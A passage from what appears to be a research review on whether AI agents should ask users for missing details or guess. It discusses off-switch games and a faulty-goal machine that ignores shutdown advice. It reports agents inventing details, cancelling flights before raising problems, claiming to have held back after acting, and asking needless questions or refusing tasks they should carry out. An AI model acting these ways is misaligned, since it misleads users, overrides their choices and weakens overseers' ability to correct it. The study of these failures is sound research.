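An experiment in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* illustrates both cases. GPT-5-mini answered questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its false answers by more than ten percentage points. The questions were factual, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair for a fact about the traveller that no record contains.

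Extra reasoning can also hide which case the agent is in. In the same experiments, another model, gpt-oss-20b, declined to answer one question after reasoning briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", invented supporting details, and answered incorrectly. An agent that reasons at length about a traveller's motives could similarly convince itself not to ask a question it needed to ask.

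### A guess recorded as an answer

A guess that is 70% likely to be right does limited damage as long as the agent treats it as 70% likely. If the software stores the guess as the traveller's reply, later steps will treat it as certain.

Suppose a refundable ticket costs the equivalent of 10 points and lets the traveller switch to the other flight without further loss. An agent that remembers its doubt values the ordinary cheap ticket at 70 and the refundable one at 90, so it buys the refundable one. An agent that reads "the user chose price" values the ordinary ticket at 100, so it buys that one instead. The traveller then has a ticket worth 70 on average instead of 90, even though the agent reasoned correctly from the false record.

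The loss is larger when one mistake is much worse than the other. In the table above, when the court hearing is at risk and the agent is 70% sure the traveller would say "price", the best guess is the fast flight, worth 58, because it guards against the less likely but far worse mistake. If a model gives "price" as its best prediction and the agent treats that as the traveller's answer, the agent ignores the 30% chance that it is wrong and books the cheap flight. The expected result is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230.

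The risk of error also grows with each guess. An agent that fills five independent gaps, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all five right only 59% of the time. If the log records these guesses as the user's choices, the agent has no reason to doubt them in later steps. It may even infer from "chose price" that the traveller would accept a hotel an hour from the venue. Pu and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in this way when an agent silently assumes a missing value.

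A stated assumption avoids most of this, because later steps can still see the doubt.

### Machines that gain by deferring

In the calculations so far, the agent asks because a programmer gave it a rule for asking. Researchers have also looked for designs in which a machine defers to people without such a rule, because deferring serves its own goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which only the human knows. Researchers call these assistance games. The robot can score well only by finding out what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach.

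Watching people is a poor substitute for communicating with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the behaviour that is best for a person acting alone is not, in general, the best way to inform a robot. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth 0.52 each to the person and staples 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, which are worth 0.04 more than one of each. A robot that can infer only that the person prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, would then make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each to signal near-indifference, and the robot interpreted the signal correctly, it would make 50 of each, worth 50.

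Watching what a person does does not always reveal their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when one action is ideal under two different goals, a machine that sees a person take it may still be unable to tell which goal they have, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if a traveller's cheapest flight has always also been the fastest, even a long booking history contains no evidence on whether price matters more to them than time.

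*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a single decision. A robot has an action in mind but does not know whether it would benefit the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. Announcing the action and waiting is an approval request in this report's terms, since the robot has already chosen the action. But the reasoning is close to that for an input request, because the robot gains from waiting only by learning what the human wants.

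Say a booking is worth 100 if it suits the traveller and −100 if it doesn't, compared with no booking, and the robot is 70% sure that it does. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. Switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 0.7 × 100 = 70 if the traveller blocks exactly the bad bookings. The paper's main theorem is the general result that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this reasoning exactly parallels the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

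The result does not hold when the robot is certain of the booking's value. If it is sure that the booking is worth 100, it expects to learn nothing from the traveller. Any chance that they will block the booking by mistake then only lowers the expected value, so the robot defers only to someone who never makes mistakes.

It can also fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the booking. Waiting then yields 70 − 100e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.3. For a robot that is 98% sure, e must be below 0.02. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches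 a similar conclusion, that a machine dealing with imperfectly rational people leaves its off switch working only if the machine is uncertain.

The better a model predicts the traveller, the less reason it has to consult them instead of answering for them. The same is true of a model that overestimates how well it predicts. Designers can't solve this by making the model doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the model's uncertainty has to be accurate for it to be both easy to correct and effective.

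The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of an agent and its user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows only which version the deletion code is for. Running code for the old system is never very harmful, but running code for the new system on the old one crashes the computer. Even with a perfectly rational person, the average payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs old-system code at once and waits only with new-system code.

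They also prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When neither knows everything the other does, one side can pass on all it has observed, and the other can then safely decide alone. For example, an agent can show the traveller both fares and both arrival times and let them choose, or it can ask about the traveller's constraints and then book by itself. An auto-answer does neither, because it passes no information between the agent and the traveller.

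### A machine with the wrong goal

These results assume that the machine is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a machine with a faulty model of human reward may have no incentive to obey, however much it learns from people. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises. If it learns that θ is 1, its estimate rises to 54, while the true value is −50. The error occurs together with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5 points, more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

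A booking agent could fail in the same way. It asks whether price or time matters more, the traveller answers "time", and a sign error makes it rank the longest journey first. The agent correctly resolved its uncertainty about the traveller's priority, but made a mistake in ranking the journeys.

Carey argues that a machine made uncertain about its reward function as well would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that calculating over every possible world and set of values is intractable. He instead looks for a small part of the system that works even if the rest is wrong. When he hard-codes his machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can secure an average payoff of 0.9, though the failure returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the instruction applies.

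A modest example of such a part is Claude Code's rule that no permission mode approves the question tool automatically. Once Claude has called the tool, the rule applies even if Claude is certain of the answer. But the rule has no effect if Claude never asks the question, a weakness similar to the one Carey found in his own fix.

### Preferences formed by the question

Decision theory and assistance games both assume that θ exists before anyone asks. In the original assistance game, θ is fixed and the human observes it at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows θ to change from round to round, but the person still has a definite preference in each round.

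The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no preference ready and build one when they have to respond. In his best-known evidence, many people who choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize still put a higher price on the second bet. If they were reporting a preference they already had, choosing and pricing should rank the bets the same way.

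On this view, a traveller who has never weighed $300 against nine hours may come to prefer one option if the form lists "$300 cheaper" first, and the other if it lists "nine hours longer" first. An auto-answer risks being wrong, and it also skips the step in which the traveller would have made up their mind.

The best reply uses Slovic's own evidence. Those reversals are systematic, so an observer can predict them, and a model might forecast quite well how a traveller will answer a given form. And if the order of the options can change the answer, the traveller's click is weaker evidence of what they want. A prediction from ten earlier choices might match what they would endorse on reflection better than one hurried reply does.

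That reply works against the view that every answer reports a hidden fact. It is a weaker argument against asking, because a person who considers a question can do more than pick one of its options. The traveller might ask whether there is a third flight, or realise that the trip isn't worth either fare. A model that only predicts which of two options the traveller will click would miss both responses. This argument doesn't apply to dates or settled tastes. When people form a preference while answering, the agent's wording helps shape it, so asking isn't neutral either.

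### A predicted choice and a choice made

A vote counts because the citizen cast it, so a pollster's prediction cannot replace it, even with 99% accuracy. The same holds, on a small scale, for booking a flight. If a traveller chooses the cheap flight, the nine extra hours result from their own decision. If a model chooses it for them, they can fairly object, even if they would have made the same choice.

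The value of information does not capture this difference, because the formula assigns 100 to the right flight whether the agent asked or guessed. Maximising expected utility can even mean overruling the person. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that a traveller prefers price, and believes that people click the wrong option 10% of the time. The traveller clicks "time". By the rules of probability, the agent should still be 84% sure that they prefer price, and booking the cheap flight has the higher expected utility, at 84 against 49. But the choice is the traveller's, so the agent could reasonably ask whether they meant "time" but has no right to decide that they didn't.

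The strongest reply is that people delegate decisions to travel agents, assistants and relatives all the time. Nobody thinks a secretary usurps an employer's authority by booking the usual hotel. Requiring people to answer every small question themselves would burden them, even if the aim was to respect them. Authority to act can also rest on a presumption about what someone would want, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient.

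But the person chose to delegate and set limits on that delegation. The doctor's presumption holds only while the patient cannot answer. A sleeping traveller also cannot answer for a few hours, which may justify placing a provisional hold on a seat more easily than buying a nonrefundable ticket. Dong and colleagues add that users should remain free to decline a question or to have the agent proceed without an answer, so a model that replies in the user's name makes that decision for them.

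## Experiments on whether agents ask or guess

An agent must notice that information is missing before it can judge how useful an answer would be. Researchers test whether agents notice by giving them incomplete instructions and recording whether they ask, guess or stop.

Agents did poorly in early experiments. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined the instructions that real users give to tool-using models, analysed the errors, and built a benchmark called Noisy ToolBench. The agents made up missing values in their tool calls instead of asking for them, according to the summary in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues also wrote a prompting method, Ask-when-Needed, that tells the agent to question the user whenever unclear instructions hinder it. This method did significantly better on the benchmark than existing methods, which suggests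 that the agents could ask but needed to be told to.

A few months later, programming agents still went ahead without asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of 500 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark. In the full version, the agent reads the whole issue and can't ask anything. In the hidden version, it reads a summary that leaves out details, and its instructions don't mention asking questions. In the interactive version, it reads a summary and may question a simulated user, a language model that has the full issue. The drop in performance from full to hidden measures how much the missing details matter, and the rise from hidden to interactive measures how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking.

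None of the models asked questions unless explicitly prompted to. The rise in success from the hidden to the interactive setting is also hard to interpret, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing as well as the full issue. An agent that asks may therefore succeed because the user told it which files to change, not because it recovered a missing requirement.

### Removing a detail from a task

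Some missing details hardly matter, and a test of asking should separate them from the ones that do. Pu and colleagues did this with LHAW, a method for removing information from long tasks and measuring how much this hurts performance. They took tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. They kept only tasks that agents could complete, or make substantial progress on, with full instructions, so that a failure on the shortened version would suggest that the missing information was the cause.

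A language model then splits each prompt into small pieces and labels each one as a goal, a constraint, an input or a piece of context. It also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The pieces most worth removing have the highest value of

```
priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)
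```

The required name of an output file scores 1, because the task fails without it and the agent can't find it in its environment. The name of an input file scores 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

One task from TheAgentCompany asks for a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky blue (#87CEEB) header cells and all values horizontally centred. Pu and colleagues can remove these two details in three ways. They can delete them, which leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells" and "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". They can also replace the colour with a vague phrase, "a specific shade of blue", or a generic one, "an appropriate color".

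Agents then attempt the shortened task several times with nobody to ask, and a script records which checkpoints each attempt passes. If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it is divergent. If every attempt succeeds, it is benign, because agents can evidently fill it without asking. Pu and colleagues discard a variant if the shortened prompt is still a complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". They generated 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany and discarded 18. Of the rest, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The final collection of 285 variants has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

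These classes depend on luck as well as on stakes. An agent that guesses at random between "price" and "time" will be wrong three times in a row only one time in eight, so this gap would seldom count as outcome-critical, even if a wrong guess made the traveller miss a court hearing. A missing colour code or file name would count as outcome-critical much more easily because it is harder to guess.

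Deleting details can also leave more obvious gaps than people leave in real requests. An instruction to make sure that cell values "are in their cells" makes no sense, so an attentive reader would suspect a missing word. A real manager is more likely to write "make the header a nice blue", which looks complete. In a trial on the office tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the variants with deleted details, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may let it notice that something is missing. The 285 variants all use deletion, so agents may notice gaps less often in ordinary requests than in these tests.

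### What asking wins back

In the main experiment, each agent worked on the variants both with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. Another language model, GPT-4.1 by default, played the user and answered only from the original prompt and a list of the removed values. If an agent asked about the spreadsheet header, the simulated user would give the color code #87CEEB. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, and how often it asked when it had the tool.

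| Benchmark | Model | Full instructions | Details removed | Removed, may ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 29 | 35 | 79 |
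| | GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 32 | 37 | 18 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

On MCP-Atlas, removing one or two details cut success by about half, and asking recovered more than half of the loss for most models. Asking helped most on the 50 outcome-critical variants, where the models solved 8% to 14% without asking and 52% to 76% with asking. The low scores without asking mostly reflect how Pu and colleagues sorted the variants, because they classed a variant as outcome-critical only if agents kept failing it. But the sorting did not guarantee that asking would help. On the 20 benign variants, every model solved at least 90% without asking.

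The type of missing detail also made a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.5 lacked a constraint, such as a limit or a date range, it solved 37% of the MCP-Atlas tasks without asking questions and 78% when it could ask. When it lacked background context, it solved 92% either way. A traveller's budget is a constraint, the kind of detail that agents guessed badly and could recover by asking.

The results for code repair were different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing from it, yet it solved 79% of the incomplete tasks, more than any other model solved without asking. It solved 45% of the outcome-critical tasks, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows what a fix must do. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical tasks without asking and 71% with asking. Whether an agent needs to ask a person for missing information can therefore depend on the model as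 well as the task.

Most agents didn't get back to their original scores even when they had someone to ask, probably partly because they asked poor questions. According to a language model's ratings of the transcripts, agents asked too little in 26% of the runs where they asked questions, and in 48% of such runs that failed. Answers may also come too late to repair the cascading errors that Pu and colleagues warn of.

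The experiment's design favours both asking and guessing. Agents with the question tool also read a warning that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The ask rates in the table therefore describe agents that had been warned, and GPT-5.2 might well have asked in far fewer than 97% of runs without the warning. The scoring favours guessing because one correct guess in three attempts counts as success, whereas a traveller gets only one booking.

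The simulated user is the largest simplification, because it replies at once, has an exact value for every detail that was removed, and never has to make up its mind. Pu and colleagues also deliberately left out requests with several valid readings, and they count questions about preferences among these. The gains show how much asking helps when someone has a definite answer, such as the date by which the traveller must be home. They are weak evidence of how much it helps a traveller who hasn't yet decided between price and time. Separate experiments test how faithfully a model can imitate such a person.

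### Agents without a warning

Ordinary users don't warn an agent that they have left something out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three deep-research agents without such a warning. These agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, use fairly small models trained for this work. The third uses GPT-5.4, a general model, with the same search tools as DR Tulu.

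This study based its gaps on how three junior researchers used DR Tulu over two weeks, rewriting their questions whenever a report missed what they wanted. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 originals, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and checked the resulting 1,922 variants by hand. When they tested the method on the researchers' own questions, another model could barely tell the rewritten versions from the human ones, with 58% and 54% correct in two attempts. These gaps are therefore more natural than LHAW's deletions, although they are based on only three researchers' questions.

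Wen and colleagues used a model to sort each run into one of three groups: the agent asked for clarification and held back its report, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing the missing information. The model's labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across three benchmarks, for questions with every removable kind of detail taken out.

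| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the other two models on these questions, though it asked less often when a question was missing less information. When a question had lost only its precise technical terms, GPT-5.4 asked in 9.5% of runs on two of the benchmarks and never on the third. When a question lacked only a preference, it asked in at most 2.1% of runs.

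The setting partly explains the low ask rates. DR Tulu doesn't support multi-turn conversations, so asking the user a question would end the job without a report. The runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing the missing information are harder to excuse, because it could have stated an assumption in one sentence.

The agents wrote worse reports when they did not ask for the missing details. The ResearchQA benchmark scores a report from 0 to 1 on how much of the expected content it covers. When every removable detail was taken out of the questions, DR Tulu's score fell from 0.79 to 0.29, GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22 and Tongyi DeepResearch's from 0.84 to 0.33. One question, about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, lost its mention of the operation. The new report drifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues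 could check, the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before. A reader who checked only the citations would have no reason to suspect that the report answered a different question.

Removing a preference did the least harm, often too little to be statistically significant. This is weak evidence for guessing preferences, because the scoring measures coverage of the benchmark's expected content and may barely reflect whether a reader got the kind of comparison they wanted. ResearchQA also had only 27 variants of this type.

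In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues offer the likely explanation that agents mainly notice large gaps, which do more damage whatever the agent does next. The comparison therefore shows that stating an assumption rarely rescues a report by itself, but not that it makes the report worse. The main benefit of stating an assumption comes when the reader sees it and corrects it, and the experiment stopped before that point.

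### Telling complete tasks from incomplete ones

An agent that always asks questions would get a top score on a test made up only of incomplete tasks. Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain, released in July 2026, to prevent this. It has 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change to the request, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out the complete task, but in the altered one it should refuse or ask for clarification before taking any critical action. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

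Software checks whether the agent called a tool that changes something, such as a payment or a deletion, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal or a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%.

The changes fall into eight categories, including missing information, conflicting evidence and broken tools. In the category closest to an input request, the altered task lacks a value that the agent needs. Scores in that category ranged from 34.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged about 51%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once, so a difference of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between the two Gemini models is much larger. On pairs where Gemini 3 Flash completed the full task, it held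 back on the incomplete one 37% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Across all categories, the models handled 80.6% of the complete tasks correctly and 59.1% of the altered ones, so their more common mistake was acting when they should have held back. Skill at a task didn't help them notice that it was faulty. If anything, a model that completed the original task was slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at holding back.

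Agents sometimes notice a problem with a request too late. One task in the benchmark's sandbox is to cancel a flight and rebook it under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller without a flight. In 2.6% of the runs on altered tasks, agents took a critical action but claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, they held back without saying so, and a user would have to work out that the agent was waiting for something.

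AgentAbstain scores a refusal and a question as equally correct. An agent gets the same credit for "I can't book this" as for "Which date?", though only the question tells the traveller what information is missing. The scores therefore measure whether agents know when to stop, and only indirectly whether they ask.

### Needless questions

The complete tasks in AgentAbstain are the clearest check on excessive caution. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the altered tasks (79.0%) than on the complete ones (76.5%). It failed almost a quarter of the tasks it should have carried out. That figure is an upper limit on needless questions and refusals, because it also includes tasks the model attempted but didn't finish. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem. It passed 91.7% of the complete tasks but only 43.6% of the altered ones.

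LHAW used a model to check whether agents asked about things that were already in the prompt or that they could have worked out. This check found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked questions, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates of asking too little were in roughly the opposite order, from 21% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates exclude runs in which the agent asked nothing, so they understate how often agents ask too little.

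Some of the judge's standards are debatable. It faulted the quality of the questions in 97% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any, mainly because the agent put several questions into one message. But Claude Code's question tool allows up to four at a time, and a person might prefer to be interrupted once rather than four times.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when interrupting its user is more disruptive. They varied the description of the user given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. With a supervisor who was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and being able to ask raised the share of checkpoints it passed by 25.6 percentage points. With a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Under the original prompt, which described no particular user, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. The supervisor answered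 80 more questions than the user in the original prompt for an extra 2.3 points, which is worthwhile only if the supervisor has time to spare.

The agent also chose reasonably well when to ask. It asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical gaps with the supervisor, and 0.22 on benign gaps with the executive. A sentence about the user's time can thus reduce needless questions, but it can also prevent some useful ones.

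A prompt can also increase unnecessary questions. On the office tasks, Pu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to write an explicit plan before acting. It then asked questions in 88% of runs with benign gaps, compared with 58% under the simplest prompt, even though it had solved all the benign tasks without asking. It asked less often when the gaps were outcome-critical, in 77% of runs. The test included only 15 benign variants, but the pattern suggests that a planning agent lists things it doesn't know without checking whether they matter.

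The other experiments provide less evidence on this point. Wen and colleagues report how often agents ask when details are missing, but not how often they ask when nothing is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*'s three-way comparison, agents given the full issue can't ask questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have asked unnecessary ones.

### Catching an assumption before it takes effect

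If agents often fail to detect their own guesses, a separate program might detect them. She and colleagues built a guardrail that examines each tool call before it runs. The guardrail allows calls that only read information and puts the rest through three checks.

The guardrail first uses a language model to check whether the tool suits the agent's current step. It then looks for the source of each value in the call. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user wrote that they owe two months' rent at $850 a month, because the figure follows from the request. A date with no source fails. Text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt. Finally, a model works out which actions would fit the request without seeing the one the agent proposed, so that it can't simply justify the agent's choice. If more than one action fits, the guardrail treats the agent's choice as an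 assumption. "Book me a flight" fits both the cheap flight and the fast one, so the guardrail should stop either booking and let the agent ask.

To test this, She and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Agent-SafetyBench tasks that lack necessary information. Two of the researchers read every record and marked the unsupported actions. GPT-5 had acted without support in 148 of 182 records (81%). The tasks were chosen to provoke this error, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use, but it shows how readily a capable model fills in missing information.

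They also used records of GPT-4 doing office tasks in another benchmark, WorkBench. For comparison, they tried asking a model in a plain prompt whether the action is misaligned, and giving it a single prompt that describes the search for sources. The table gives averages over the 11 models they used as judges.

| | Plain prompt | Single prompt about sources | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed unsupported actions, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
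| Missed wrong actions, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Stopped justified actions, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Stopped successful tasks, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The guardrail's low miss rate on Agent-SafetyBench is impressive because even small models achieved it. But the guardrail used the same definition of an unsupported action as the people who marked the records, which makes close agreement easier. On WorkBench, which judges an action by whether it matches a fixed solution, the guardrail missed almost a fifth of the errors. The guardrail also relies on the agent's own plan for each step, so if the agent misread the request when it made the plan, every later action may look justified.

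The evidence on needless stops is limited. Only 34 records from Agent-SafetyBench contained no unsupported action, so 14.5% is about five records. She and colleagues found no statistically significant increase over the plain prompt, but they caution that the sample may be too small to detect one.

Most actions in daily use are probably fine, so even a modest rate of needless stops could mean that most stops are needless. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 tasks contain an unsupported action. At the rates measured on Agent-SafetyBench, the guardrail would catch 49 of those 50 but also stop about 138 of the other 950, so nearly three in four of its stops would be needless.

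## Experiments on training models to ask

A guardrail can stop an agent that has guessed, but the agent still has to come up with a useful question. Ordinary training gives it little practice at this. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that language models learn mainly to answer questions and get little guidance on when to ask one.

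In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, asking a question improves the score only when the reply is helpful and the model uses it correctly, while a guess scores well whenever it happens to be right. If none of the attempts includes a question, the model can't learn from them that asking helps.

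In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) show how strong this effect can be. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous queries. When they added two rewards for asking, it did so on 87.3%. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 conversations that contained clarifying questions, but after that step alone it never asked anything in the test.

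### How CIGAsk rewards a question

Li and colleagues call their method CIGAsk. In one of their examples, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses that a company can deduct from later taxable profits). The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019.

The model makes five attempts at each query. In each attempt, it can think, ask up to three questions, and answer. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the year the user meant and instructed to provide only the detail the model asks for and to push back on vague questions.

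A copy of the model that training leaves unchanged then grades each question. It calculates how probable the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation, and again with the reply removed:

```
gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with reply)
     − ln P(correct answer | conversation without reply)
```

If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is about 0.42. If the reply only repeated the query, the reward would be roughly zero. Because the formula depends on the ratio, a rise from 0.02 to 0.08 also gives a reward of 0.42, though the model would still probably get the answer wrong. Unlike the value of information, the gain doesn't account for how serious a mistake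 would be.

The other reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query and gets no bonus for answering one directly.

A fully correct answer is worth 1. Before CIGAsk rescales the rewards, a model that asks about the year and then answers correctly scores 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72, while a model that guesses the year and happens to be right scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

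The table gives results for 1,952 queries from PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial tables. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. All rows use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
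| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Rewards for the answer and the gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Rewards for the answer and for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk, all three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Prompting alone worked poorly. When the untrained model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. On the carryforward query, a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. On the same query, CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

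When training left out the reward for when to ask, about twice as many of the model's questions failed. In many of these failures, the model wrote a question and then a plausible reply to it, without waiting for the user. The model produced these auto-answers without any timer or setting.

CIGAsk still asks many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, CIGAsk would make about 14 warranted requests for clarification and 22 needless ones per 100 queries. The number of needless requests seems to depend on the underlying model. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would mean 13 warranted requests and about 3 needless ones per 100 queries.

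Li and colleagues also compare CIGAsk with the published results of two earlier training methods. On the same underlying models, CIGAsk's answers scored 0.774 against 0.726 for one method and 0.709 against 0.681 for the other. The earlier methods followed different test procedures, so these margins are less reliable than the differences in the table. CIGAsk also outperformed fine-tuning when trained separately on two other sets of questions. On one set, made up of general-knowledge questions that are mostly ambiguous, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

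### Questions that a user can answer

A question about exactly the information that is missing can still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) accounted for this when training CLARITI, a small model that questions the user before a separate programming agent starts work on a software issue.

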